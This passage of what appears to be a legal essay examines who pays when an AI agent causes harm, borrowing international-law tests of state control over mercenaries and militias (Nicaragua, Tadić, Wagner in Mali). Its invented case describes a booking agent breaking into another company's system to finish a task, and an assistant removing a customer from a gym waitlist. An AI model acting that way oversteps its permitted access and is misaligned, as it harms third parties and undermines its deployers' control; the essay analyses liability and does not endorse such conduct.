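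Neither treaty's definition is much help to a victim who wants compensation. The UN convention expressly leaves the rules on state responsibility unchanged. Even in criminal trials, prosecutors have often not needed the word "mercenary". In 1971 a court in Khartoum convicted the German soldier Rolf Steiner of preparing to wage war against Sudan, under provisions that began with "whosoever" and so applied to everyone. In 2025 Finland convicted Yan Petrovsky of war crimes, although Finnish law has no separate offence of being a mercenary. Bamigboye and Kinsey use both cases to argue that the law should define the offence more by what people do and who enables them, and less by who they are.

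Article 47 can't be applied to an AI agent, which has no nationality, salary or desire for private gain. Even if it could, it would be a poor model for allocating liability. A member of a party's armed forces cannot be a mercenary, so a victim who proves that a fighter was a mercenary also proves that the hiring state is not automatically responsible for him as a soldier. The victim would then need another ground for making the state pay.

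### The rule that makes a state pay

Article 3 of *Hague Convention IV* makes a state at war automatically responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces." If the state violates the convention's regulations, it must pay compensation "if the case demands". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats the rule and extends it to violations of the Geneva Conventions and the protocol itself. The ICRC describes this as strict responsibility. The state is responsible even if a soldier shoots prisoners against orders.

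The general law of state responsibility has a similar rule for all officials. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set it out in Article 7 of its articles on the subject. The conduct of a state organ, such as the army or police, counts as the state's even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The same applies to a private body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A state could therefore be responsible under Article 7 for a security company with legal power to run a prison, even though the company is not part of the armed forces. The rule probably would not cover a company that only has a contract to guard a warehouse.

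Article 7 covers an organ or person only when acting "in that capacity", a limit that does not appear in the wording of the Hague rule. A soldier who uses his army rifle and checkpoint to rob travellers is plainly abusing an official position, but one who robs a shop while on leave in civilian clothes may be acting only for himself. Read literally, "all acts" in the Hague rule would cover both robberies if they violated the laws of war. In its commentary, the commission treats Article 91 as confirming its own rule on disobedience and says little about this difference.

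According to the ICRC, most writers and courts think that under this rule the responsible state owes compensation to the injured state, and that individual victims have no right to claim it themselves. Human rights law, however, increasingly requires payment directly to victims. *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces* (Kalshoven, 1991) traces the rule from 1907 to 1977 to see what it offers individual claimants. Whether individuals can claim matters when applying the rule to AI, because one company's $10 million claim against another is quite unlike a settlement between governments after a war.

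Suppose a soldier and a Blackwater guard at the same checkpoint each shoot a civilian without orders and in violation of the laws of war. The United States is responsible for the soldier's shot under the Hague rule. The rule does not cover the guard's shot because he is not part of the US armed forces. US responsibility for that shot depends on the legal powers the government gave him or on how closely it controlled him.

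### An employer's narrower liability

Domestic law has a less sweeping rule for employers. An employer must compensate people harmed by an employee's wrongful act, even if the employer was not at fault, but only if the act fell within the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an 1862 English case, a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus and caused an accident. His employer's written instructions forbade this, but the company was still liable because he had been trying to win passengers for it. It would not have been liable if he had blocked the other bus purely out of personal spite.

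The break-in resembles what the bus driver did. The booking agent used an unauthorised method, but it was still trying to make a booking for the travel company. If it had finished the booking and then used the reservation company's servers to mine cryptocurrency, the mining would have been much less closely connected with its task.

However, the employer's rule doesn't apply directly to AI agents. It transfers liability for an employee's legal wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one because it is not a legal person. A court could reach the same result only by treating the agent's conduct as the company's own. Srinivasan sees a further problem when one agent delegates work to others, arguing that the rule requires a principal who authorised the specific actions. The bus case shows that this is too strict as a general statement of employers' liability. But delegation does create a practical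 difficulty, because an employer normally knows who its employees are, while a deployer may not know which other companies' agents its own agent has brought in.

### AB 316 and Air Canada's chatbot

Two recent developments prevent companies from blaming an AI system as if it were an outsider. California's AB 316, the broader of the two, would bar all three companies in the invented case from using the defence that the agent acted autonomously.

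AB 316 removes one defense, but the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, where the law now appears, defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is closer to the text than "a simple but powerful guardrail", the description that Krell, who introduced the bill, gives in Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

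These exceptions respond to an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry association. Both feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records their objection and the late amendments to clarify which defences remained. According to the committee's analysis, no defendant was known to have succeeded with the banned defence, but supporters wanted to rule it out before one did.

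Courts may find it hard to separate autonomy from foreseeability. The travel company could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent broke in on its own, but it could use much the same evidence to argue that nobody in its position would have expected a booking agent to break into another company's system. That argument would be weak in the invented case, because the company had ignored two alerts, but much stronger for a deployer that had received no warning.

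The committee's example of an attempt to use the defence was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to refund the difference.

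Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he described as "a remarkable submission". A BBC article that the Californian committee quoted attributes the phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline, but in the decision it is Rivers's interpretation of an argument that Air Canada never explained. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

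The decision is good authority that a company can't disown its chatbot, though a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. It does not establish that a company is liable for everything its AI does. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt was also a customer, to whom the airline owed a duty of care, and the chatbot was doing its ordinary job of answering questions about fares. In the invented case, the reservation company had no relationship with the travel company, and breaking into computers was not part of the booking agent's job. The tribunal also did not need to consider who had built the chatbot or whether a supplier should pay part of the damages.

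### Should a deployer answer for every unordered act?

Neither AB 316 nor *Moffatt* goes as far as the rule for armies, but lawmakers could make a deployer strictly responsible for any agent it has made part of its operations. They could adapt Article 43's membership test by asking whether the agent acts in the company's name with its credentials, whether the company's staff supervise it, and whether they can restrict it or shut it down. The booking agent would qualify, because the travel company gave it administrator credentials, received the alerts, and could presumably have stopped using it at any time.

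Such a rule has advantages. The reservation company could claim its $10 million without first finding out whether the fault lay in the model, the missing permission check or the ignored alerts. A deployer would gain nothing by giving vague instructions or failing to monitor its agent. The loss would also fall on the deployer, which chose to use the agent and expected to profit from it, rather than on the reservation company, which had no say in that choice.

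However, a state has far more control over its soldiers than most deployers have over an AI agent. An army chooses its recruits, trains them for months, and can court-martial those who disobey. The travel company could limit what its agent could access, but it could not retrain the model. The vendor was able to retrain it and had seen the dangerous behaviour in its own tests. If the deployer always bore the whole loss, the vendor would have less reason to fix the problem. This objection is much weaker if the deployer can pay the victim and then recover part of the money from its suppliers. It still matters because a small deployer might go bankrupt before recovering anything, and the victim would then need someone else to sue.

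The rule could also be harsh on individuals. Andrew, whose AI assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list, might count as the assistant's deployer because he had connected it to his own accounts and could stop using it. Paying for a cancelled gym class would do him little harm, but he would also have to pay if the assistant had damaged the gym's whole booking system. A state can spread such losses among its taxpayers, whereas a private user may have no insurance and no practical way to judge the risk.

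Formal membership is also easy to manipulate. Papua New Guinea made Sandline's men part of the state on paper to avoid one legal label, and a deployer could keep an agent formally outside the company to avoid liability. The travel company, for example, might buy completed bookings from the integrator and let the integrator hold the credentials. That would be a fair reason to shift liability if the integrator really ran the agent, but not if the travel company still set the tasks and watched the alerts.

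The better rule to borrow is employer liability. A deployer would be liable for what an agent does to carry out its task, even by methods the deployer had forbidden, but not for acts unconnected with the task. This is close to the limit in Article 7. The travel company would be liable for the break-in because the agent was trying to complete a booking, and the absence of an order would be no defence. The main argument against even this narrower rule is that it makes a careful deployer pay for a defect it could not have discovered. Current law does not go this far, since AB 316 and *Moffatt* still leave the reservation company to prove negligence or find some other basis for its claim.

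The formal membership test helps less with the two suppliers. The integrator and vendor are contracted businesses, separate from the travel company. Even if a rule treated the agent's break-in as the travel company's act, that alone would not make the company responsible for the integrator's decision to remove a permission check or the vendor's decision to disclose only some of its test results.

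## If it does not, test whether it acts in practice as part of the hirer

International tribunals have sometimes disregarded a private unit's legal separation from a state when the unit worked in practice like part of the state's forces. They developed this test case by case, and they still disagree about how much control a state must have over a private group before the state is responsible for what the group does. The test can be called "practical likeness", though neither the Hague nor the Geneva treaties contain a test by that name.

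### What the treaties leave open

The treaties come closest to such a test in their rules on lawful fighters, which require a militia to belong to a party to the conflict or to have a command responsible to one. Neither these rules nor the Hague rule that makes a state responsible for its armed forces specifies how much control the party or state must have over the fighters.

The ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal for crimes in the wars in the former Yugoslavia, looked to the Geneva Conventions in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It read "belonging" to a party as implicitly referring to control. It explained that states had accepted irregular fighters as lawful only if the side using them took responsibility for their violations. An Israeli military court had applied that principle in 1969 to captured members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. No government at war with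 Israel accepted responsibility for the group, which was illegal in Jordan, so the court held that the men did not belong to any party to the conflict.

The ICTY found no criteria in humanitarian law for deciding when a state controls a group. The ICRC's commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention suggests finding out who made the decision that led to the unlawful act. This works when a government ordered a massacre, but helps less when the government neither ordered it nor tried to prevent it. The tribunal therefore turned to the general law of state responsibility, which arbitrators had applied to irregular forces since at least the 1920s.

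### The *Zafiro* and the Chihuahua guards

In April 1898, just before the US Navy fought Spain in Manila Bay, Admiral George Dewey bought a British merchant ship, the *Zafiro*, in Hong Kong. He registered it as an American merchant ship and cleared it for Guam so that it could keep buying supplies in neutral ports, but it never traded. Most of its British officers and its Chinese crew stayed on, and a naval ensign came aboard with four men to carry out Dewey's orders.

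Three days after the battle, the ship tied up at a wharf in Cavite to take on coal. The naval officer and the merchant captain went to look at the Spanish gun batteries, and the first mate gave half the crew shore leave. Employees of the company that owned the wharf had fled the shelling, and crew members looted their homes. Britain claimed compensation for three of the employees, and an arbitral tribunal decided the case in 1925.

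The United States argued that the *Zafiro* was a merchant ship and did not meet the requirements of a Hague convention on converting merchant ships into warships. In its award, published by the United Nations, the tribunal was willing to concede the point about the convention but thought it irrelevant. It decided the ship's status by the nature of its service and the purpose for which the navy used it. The *Zafiro* supplied Dewey's squadron during a naval operation, and Dewey commanded it through the ensign, so the tribunal treated it as part of his force.

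That alone did not make the United States liable. Earlier arbitrators had distinguished between soldiers or sailors under an officer's command and marauders who had escaped it, and no officer was at the houses during the looting. The tribunal held the United States liable because the officers had seen other people looting in the town, which Spain had evacuated, and still let the crew go ashore unsupervised. It also relied on a disparaging remark by the captain about Chinese sailors, which adds nothing to the award's value as a precedent. Filipino insurgents had done some of the damage, but nobody could tell how much. The tribunal therefore made the United States pay for all of it but refused to add interest.

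In *United States on behalf of Charles S. Stephens and Bowman Stephens* (1927), the General Claims Commission considered a claim against Mexico by the brothers of Edward C. Stephens, whom an irregular guard had shot dead in the state of Chihuahua. Mexico had moved its federal troops south, and local guards without uniforms or insignia had taken over some of their work. The guards' formal status was hard to determine, but the commission found that they were acting for Mexico. It treated the guard who shot Stephens as a soldier, and he had acted under a superior who was present.

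The work the *Zafiro* and the guards did for the state therefore mattered more than the ship's registration or the guards' clothing. But both cases involved a chain of command on the spot, with a naval officer aboard the *Zafiro* and the guard's superior beside him. Neither case shows what happens when a government pays and arms a force in another country and leaves much of the fighting to the force's own commanders.

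### *Nicaragua v. United States*

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, faced that question in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, since 1981. Nicaragua sued, and the United States refused to take part in the hearings on the merits.

The Court considered two groups paid by the United States. One was the "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", operatives from unidentified Latin American countries who took part in laying mines in Nicaraguan ports and attacking oil installations. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, explains that US military or intelligence personnel paid these operatives and gave them direct instructions. The Court attributed the operatives' acts to the United States.

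The contras were a harder case. Nicaragua called them mercenaries whom the United States had recruited, organised, paid and commanded. The Court reasoned that if that were true, they would have no real autonomy, and the United States would be responsible for their offences as it would for those of any force under its command. This use of "mercenary" is almost the opposite of the definition in Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, which excludes members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict.

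The Court accepted much of Nicaragua's account. It found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, one of the main contra groups. American advisers had worked closely with the contras to plan several operations, which relied on American intelligence and supply aircraft. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, stated in an affidavit that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's political leaders and general staff. He also said the CIA had told the fighters in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, and the opposite in 1984.

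But the Court did not accept that the United States had created the contras or devised all their strategy and tactics. Former members of the old regime's National Guard and other opponents of the Sandinistas were already fighting, though in a disorganised way, before the United States became involved. In 1983 a congressional intelligence committee described the contras as an independent force that Washington could control only by stopping its aid. The Court said that such heavy dependence on aid gave the United States the potential to control the contras, but it found no clear evidence that the United States had used this potential in every field. Press reports and Nicaragua's own case also indicated that the contras kept fighting after authorisation for US military aid ended in October 1984. This counted against complete dependence, although the Court thought the contras had been completely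 dependent in the early years.

The Court concluded that the contras' alleged killings, kidnappings and torture could be attributed to the United States only if Nicaragua proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough.

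The United States still lost on other grounds. The Court held that the United States had broken its duties not to intervene in Nicaragua's affairs and not to use force by training, arming and financing the contras. A manual on psychological operations that the CIA prepared for the contras in 1983 recommended "neutralizing" selected judges and police officials in front of an assembled crowd, and hiring professional criminals for particular jobs. Chamorro said he had arranged for the pages on hired criminals and on creating "martyrs" to be torn out of the copies that went to the FDN. The Court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by producing the manual, but that this encouragement did not make the contras' crimes acts of the United States.

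### Complete dependence and effective control

The judgment yields two tests. The complete dependence test applies to the relationship as a whole. It is met only if the group depends on the state so heavily, and the state makes such full use of that dependence, that the group is merely its instrument. The effective control test applies to a particular operation and can be met even if the group is otherwise independent.

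The two tests correspond to Articles 4 and 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 4 makes a state responsible for what its organs do. Its definition of organs "includes" any person or body with that status under the state's own law, so it can also cover a group that works as an organ without the title. The Court's test for such groups is complete dependence. Article 8 covers people who are not organs but who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they do the act in question. Instructions, direction or control is each enough on its own, and the Court has treated effective control as the standard for direction and control.

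*L'organe de facto dans la responsabilité internationale* (Distefano and Hêche, 2015) traces how Articles 4 and 8 developed and distinguishes between them. Under Article 4, international law can find that a state was wrong to deny a group the status of an organ. Article 8 applies where the state was right to deny that status, but the group's conduct may still be attributed to the state. Roberto Ago's first draft, in 1971, referred only to people who in fact performed public functions or acted on the state's behalf, such as drivers who carry troops to the front in private vehicles, "volunteers" sent abroad on a secret kidnapping, or a killer hired by the secret services. The words "instructions", "direction" and "control" came into Article 8 later, after the *Nicaragua* and *Tadić* cases.

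The two tests differ most over acts the state did not order. If a group is completely dependent on a state, the state is responsible for the group's acts much as it is for those of its own soldiers, even when they disobey. The effective control test gives less certain results because the Court described it in two ways in *Nicaragua*. It required effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred, but it also wrote of proof that the United States had "directed or enforced" the abuses themselves. Cassese reads the test in the stricter way, so the United States would have had to order the abuses or force the contras to commit them. On that reading, a state would hardly ever be responsible for an act it did not order.

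Under the commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private group does not generally take on the risk that the group will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of an operation, it remains responsible even if the group ignores particular instructions. Suppose a government hires a company to hold a district, and one of the company's patrols shoots prisoners. The contract alone would not make the shooting the government's act. But if an army officer had been directing the patrol throughout its operation, the government could be responsible even though he had told the men to take prisoners alive.

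### Overall control in the *Tadić* appeal

The ICTY needed a control test for a different purpose, to decide whether the conflict in Bosnia was international. The charges at stake in Tadić's appeal, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, applied only in an international armed conflict. After the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, the Bosnian Serb army went on fighting the Bosnian government. The conflict remained international only if the Bosnian Serbs were fighting on behalf of another state, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia.

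The prosecution argued that the law of state responsibility was irrelevant to this question and that applying it would lead to absurd results. The tribunal applied it anyway, because humanitarian law had no control test of its own, but rejected effective control as the standard for organised armed groups. Its own test, overall control, requires the state both to equip and finance the group and to coordinate its military activity or help with the general planning, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. The tribunal's summary, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, describes the second requirement as taking part in "the planning and supervision of military operations". The state need not order or direct each operation.

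The tribunal kept a stricter rule for individuals and loosely organised groups, under which a state is responsible only for acts it specifically instructed or publicly approved afterwards. An organised group has a command structure and its own discipline, so a state that helps to run it can expect to influence its members. For the same reason, the tribunal held that a state with overall control of a group is responsible even for acts it did not order, including those that break its instructions. It found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army and convicted Tadić of grave breaches.

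### The Court's reply in the *Bosnian Genocide* case

In July 1995 the same army killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia had sued Yugoslavia for genocide in 1993, and Serbia was the respondent by the time the International Court of Justice gave judgment in 2007. The Court found that the massacre was genocide but refused to attribute the killings to Serbia.

The Court first found, under Article 4, that General Ratko Mladić and the other officers were not organs of Yugoslavia under Yugoslav law. They were not completely dependent on Yugoslavia either, because the Bosnian Serb leaders had differed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real independence. The Court then applied the effective control test under Article 8 and found no proof that Yugoslavia had given instructions for the massacre or controlled the operation. However, it held that Serbia had broken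 its own duties to prevent genocide and to punish those responsible.

Bosnia had relied on overall control, but the Court rejected it for two reasons. First, the ICTY tried individuals, so it had no need to rule on state responsibility. The Court accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, but the amount of involvement that makes a state part of a conflict can differ from the amount that makes it responsible for a particular crime. Second, the Court thought that the test went well beyond Article 8 and stretched the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

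Cassese finds this reasoning circular. The Court had announced effective control in 1986 without citing any state practice, the commission had adopted it because of that judgment, and the Court then cited the commission's article as evidence of customary law. Cassese was a judge in the *Tadić* appeal, so he was defending his own work, but his criticism is serious. It doesn't show that overall control has better support, though. Eatwell (2019), in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, argues that the ICTY misinterpreted earlier decisions, including those of the US–Mexican commission that decided the *Stephens* claim. That claim does look like weak support for a test of control from a distance, since the guard's superior was with him.

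Distefano and Hêche argue that complete dependence, which they regard as a new test created in 2007, closely resembles overall control. Both tests concern the whole relationship and cover acts the state did not order. But complete dependence is much harder to prove in practice. The Bosnian Serb army met the ICTY's test of overall control but not the Court's test of complete dependence, though the ICTY was considering events in 1992 and the Court a massacre in 1995.

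| Test | What the state must have done | What a claimant has to prove | Does it cover unordered acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | Run the group as an instrument with no real independence | Near-total reliance on the state's support, and the state's use of it to dictate strategy and tactics | Yes, if the group was acting in its role for the state |
| Effective control | Directed or controlled the specific operation | Orders, plans or commanders that connect the state to that operation | Only if they occurred in an operation that the state controlled, and not at all on Cassese's reading |
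| Overall control | Supported an organised group and helped to organise, coordinate or plan its operations | Money or equipment, and a part in the general planning | Yes |

### Wagner and the Africa Corps in Mali

Wagner's war in Mali is a good test of these rules because the group had ties to two states. Mali's military government brought in Wagner in late 2021 and reportedly paid it $10 million a month. In June 2023, after Wagner's failed mutiny, President Vladimir Putin said Russia had paid the group more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion. After Wagner's leader died that August, the Kremlin created the Africa Corps, which deployed to Mali in late 2024. Wagner announced its withdrawal in June 2025. By some estimates, former Wagner fighters make up 75 to 80 percent of the Africa Corps.

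Freeman and Ghahremani, in *Symposium on PMSCs*, apply the Court's tests to both forces. They doubt that Wagner was an organ of Russia, because no Russian law made it one and it had considerable autonomy. They reach a similar conclusion about Mali. Some Wagner fighters reportedly wore Malian uniforms, but the group also operated without Malian troops, which suggests it was not completely dependent on Mali. Gurin, who thinks Wagner fits the treaty definition of armed forces, concedes that whether it was a state body can depend on the context and the outcome a lawyer wants.

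The case for treating the Africa Corps as an organ of Russia is stronger. Moscow calls it a company, but it is part of the defence ministry, and Russian military intelligence oversees it. A state is responsible for a body that works as one of its organs, even if the state does not call it one. If the Africa Corps is such an organ, Russia would be responsible even for killings that its commanders had forbidden, and nobody would have to trace the killings to an order from Moscow.

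The effective control test points towards Mali instead, at least for some operations. Freeman and Ghahremani find no evidence that Russia directed Wagner's operations there, whereas Malian officers led some of the joint ones. Wagner led other joint operations and carried out some alone, so a court would have to examine each operation separately. At Diallassagou in 2023, Wagner fighters were reportedly about to execute around thirty men against the instructions of Malian commanders, and the defence minister had to stop them. Freeman and Ghahremani treat this as evidence of Malian control. It shows that a minister could stop the fighters, but also that they were ready to ignore the Malian officers on the spot.

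Freeman and Ghahremani do not apply the overall control test, which could change the result for both countries. Russia clearly supported Wagner, but the money Putin described presumably paid for Wagner's part in the war in Ukraine. A claimant would still need evidence that Russia helped to plan Wagner's campaign in Mali. Such evidence would be easier to find for the Africa Corps, since Russia's defence ministry runs it. Mali paid Wagner and fought beside it in major operations, including the capture of the northern town of Kidal in November 2023, so it probably helped with the general planning. However, allies also plan operations together without either controlling the other, and the wording of the test does little to distinguish joint planning from control.

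| Force and state | Complete dependence | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Russia | Unlikely | No evidence that Russia directed operations in Mali | Possible, with proof that Russia helped to plan the campaign |
| Wagner and Mali | Unlikely | Yes for operations that Malian officers directed | Arguable for the whole campaign |
| Africa Corps and Russia | Strong case that it is a state organ | Not yet shown for particular operations | Likely |
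| Africa Corps and Mali | Unlikely | Depends on the operation | Arguable |

The results differ most for a killing that nobody ordered. If a Wagner patrol with no Malian officers shot several villagers, Mali would not be responsible under the complete dependence test, because Wagner was too independent, or under the effective control test, because Mali did not direct the patrol. Mali could be responsible under the overall control test if it had helped to plan the wider campaign. If an Africa Corps patrol did the same, Russia could be responsible under Article 4 without any evidence about the patrol's orders. In a joint massacre such as the one at Moura, Mali would be responsible for its own soldiers' part under any of these tests.

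Russia and Mali can both be responsible for the same act. The main exception is for a state organ that one country lends to another. If Mali had exclusive direction and control of the Africa Corps, only Mali would be responsible for what the Corps did there. Freeman and Ghahremani think there would be a strong argument for this if the contract between the two countries gave Mali such authority. But exclusive Malian control is hard to reconcile with the role of Russian military intelligence, and the terms of the contracts are not public.

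A state can also become responsible for an act by adopting it as its own afterwards. Mali has taken credit for counter-terrorism operations that its army carried out with Wagner, but in mid-2023 its foreign minister told the UN that no other foreign force was taking part in its field operations. In any case, praising a military victory would not usually amount to adopting the killings that went with it.

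### How strict the test should be

A strict test makes it easy for a state to have others do what it could not lawfully do itself. It can pay for a militia, arm it and choose its enemies, then avoid responsibility by leaving individual operations to local commanders. The state also holds most of the documents that would show who gave the orders. Rowe argues in *In Search of Lost Crime* that the Court should adopt the overall control test for armed conflicts for this reason. He notes that the number of conflicts within states more than doubled between 2001 and 2016, and that only a third of armed conflicts in 2018 had just two sides. Many of the smaller armed groups in such wars have a foreign sponsor.

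Cassese also argues that a state should be responsible for its agents' acts even when it did not order them. If a state hires a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat and the detective mistreats the diplomat, the state should be responsible, even though it hired him to do the opposite. Cassese sees no reason to treat a state's use of an armed group differently. He cites the Spanish government's view, in the commission's commentary, that a state could otherwise abuse the rule because victims would usually have no way to prove whether its agent had followed orders.

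The strict test can also discourage supervision. When Mali's defence minister stopped the executions at Diallassagou, he may have saved some thirty lives, but he also created evidence that Mali controlled Wagner. A more cautious government might not have intervened. The *Zafiro* award encouraged supervision, because it made the United States pay for its officers' failure to supervise the crew. But the tribunal had already found that the ship was part of Dewey's force, whereas in *Nicaragua* the court treated the contras as separate from the United States because control had not been proven.

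A loose test can make a sponsor answer for crimes it could not have stopped. The contras kept fighting after the United States lost the authority to give them military aid, and the Bosnian Serb leaders sometimes differed with Belgrade over strategy. *Tadić* reduces this risk by requiring that the sponsor help with planning as well as provide money, but helping to plan a campaign does not give a government control over every patrol. *Does Russia Exercise Overall Control over the Wagner Group* (2023), an expert discussion prompted by the war in Ukraine, describes overall control as an appealing way to attribute Wagner's conduct to Russia. But after considering how the test would apply to other situations, it finds some merit in the Court's objection that the test stretches a state's responsibility too far.

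Eatwell accepts that the effective control test lets sponsors of terrorism or international crimes avoid responsibility by keeping their distance from their proxies, but she does not want to replace it with overall control. She proposes making a state responsible for its complicity when it encourages or facilitates certain crimes. Her proposal is more convincing than lowering the test for attribution because it distinguishes a state that arms a militia known for killing prisoners from one that had no reason to expect such killings. It also builds on the Court's 1986 and 2007 judgments, which found the United States and Serbia responsible for their own conduct without attributing the fighters' crimes to them. The main difficulty is that a victim would still have to prove what the state knew, often from the same secret files that would show who gave the orders.

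## Apply the control tests to the AI deployer, integrator and vendor

International tribunals measured a state's control over a private force by looking at who supplied the force's money, weapons, orders and commanders. Most of these have no direct equivalent in software, so a court that wants to borrow the tests must first decide what counts as control of an AI agent. That control consists mostly of settings and access rights, which people can check.

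### What there is to control

Applying the control tests to an AI agent depends mostly on seven facts. The first four are who sets the agent's goal, who trains the model and may later alter it, who writes the standing instructions (the text the agent receives at the start of every task), and who grants its tools and the credentials that let it into other systems. The other three are who reads the logs of what the agent has done, who pushes updates, and who can stop it.

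The invented case does not specify where the model runs. If the vendor hosts it, the agent has to send requests to the vendor's computers as it works, and the vendor could in principle monitor those requests and block them. If the software firm runs a copy on its own machines, the vendor may not be able to do either.

| Control fact | Travel company (deployer) | Software firm (integrator) | Model vendor |
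|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Yes, it assigns the bookings | Only by designing the product for bookings | No |
| Trains or alters the model | No | No | Yes |
| Writes the standing instructions | May add its own preferences | Yes | No, though its training sets general limits |
| Grants tools and credentials | Gave administrator credentials | Supplied the tools and removed a permission check | No |
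| Reads the logs | Received two alerts and ignored them | Only if the contract gives it access | Only if it hosts the model, and then only in part |
| Pushes updates | No, though it may be able to refuse them | Yes, to the product | Yes, to the model |
| Can stop the agent | Yes, by withdrawing the credentials | Only if it runs the product or can disable it | Only if it hosts the model |

Several of these entries are powers that nobody used. The travel company could have withdrawn the credentials after the first alert, and the vendor could have retrained the model after its tests. Whether a power was used matters because in *Nicaragua* the mere potential to control the contras did not make the United States responsible for their crimes.

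The table's entries can also change over time. The software firm's product could block some of the agent's riskier steps until the firm removed the permission check. A court should therefore fill in the table as of the day of the break-in, and look separately at the earlier choices that made the break-in possible.

### Complete dependence

The agent was completely dependent on each of the three companies. It could not plan without the model, had no tools without the product and could not use the administrator account without the travel company's credentials. The International Court devised this test to assess one force's dependence on one patron, so it offers no way to choose among three companies that could each have disabled the agent by withholding their contribution.

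The vendor's customers depend on its model, but the test also requires the sponsor to use that dependence to run the group as its instrument. The vendor does not choose the bookings and has never heard of the travel company. Its power to cut off a customer, like Washington's power to stop aid, is not control by itself. If dependence were enough, the result would be especially odd for the vendor. Thousands of customers run agents that depend on its model in the same way, and it would have to answer for all of them, including agents whose owners had set them up recklessly.

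A court could also apply the test in reverse and ask whether a supplier is its customer's instrument. A vendor with thousands of customers is not, because it could survive losing almost any of them, but an integrator could be. If the travel company were the software firm's only customer, paid all its bills and told its engineers what to build, a court might fairly treat the removal of the permission check as the travel company's own decision. Nothing in the invented case suggests such a close relationship.

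### Effective control

This test depends on who directed or controlled the operation in which the harm occurred. Nobody ordered the break-in or was directing the agent's steps when it happened. On Cassese's strict reading, which requires the sponsor to have ordered or forced the wrongful act, none of the three companies is responsible.

The International Law Commission's commentary allows a looser reading, under which a state that controls an operation remains responsible when its forces ignore specific instructions. The reservation company could call the whole booking task the operation and argue that the travel company controlled it. But the travel company gave the agent a goal and left it to choose the steps, much as a government might hire a company to hold a district. An army officer directing a patrol exercises considerably more control. The argument would be stronger if an employee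 had approved each of the agent's steps, but companies buy agents largely to avoid that work.

Under the effective control test, therefore, nobody tends to be responsible when an agent does something nobody ordered, and this gap widens as companies leave agents to work alone for longer. The test would also discourage companies from supervising their agents, as it can discourage states from supervising those who act for them. A company would create evidence of its own control by having staff approve an agent's actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises, but not by leaving the agent unattended overnight.

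The two ignored alerts do not change the result. They are good evidence that the travel company was careless, because it failed to use the control it had, but they do little to show that it was directing the agent.

### Overall control

The reservation company would do better under the overall control test, which requires support for a group and a part in organising, coordinating or planning its operations. The travel company gave the agent credentials and planned its work in outline by assigning the bookings. The software firm supplied the tools and wrote the instructions the agent follows when making its own plans. A vendor that only licenses a standard model supplies equipment but has no part in planning bookings. If its engineers had helped decide what the agent does at a closed booking page, the vendor would be much closer to meeting the test.

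However, the Yugoslavia tribunal confined the test to organised groups, and its stricter rule for individuals would again attribute the break-in to nobody. A single agent has no command structure, so the analogy works only if something else carries a company's influence to it. Standing instructions and permission checks arguably do, even though agents, like militias, don't always follow their instructions.

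| Test | Travel company | Software firm | Model vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | Not met, because the agent depends equally on the others | Not met, for the same reason | Not met, and the vendor does not run the agent's work |
| Effective control | Not met, unless its staff directed the task | Not met | Not met |
| Overall control, by analogy | Met | Probably met | Not met, unless it helped to design the agent |

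For the travel company, the overall control test gives much the same result as an employer's liability for what an employee does to carry out the job. The test adds less when applied to the suppliers. The reservation company would gain more by proving that the software firm removed a permission check than by proving that the firm generally controlled the agent, because removing the check may have been wrongful in itself.

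### When a state uses the AI

International lawyers face the same gap with autonomous weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska 2022, *Israel Law Review*) reports that a few have concluded that a state is not responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless the state had direct and effective control of what the machine did. Others have looked for ways to attribute the machine's conduct to the state that uses it.

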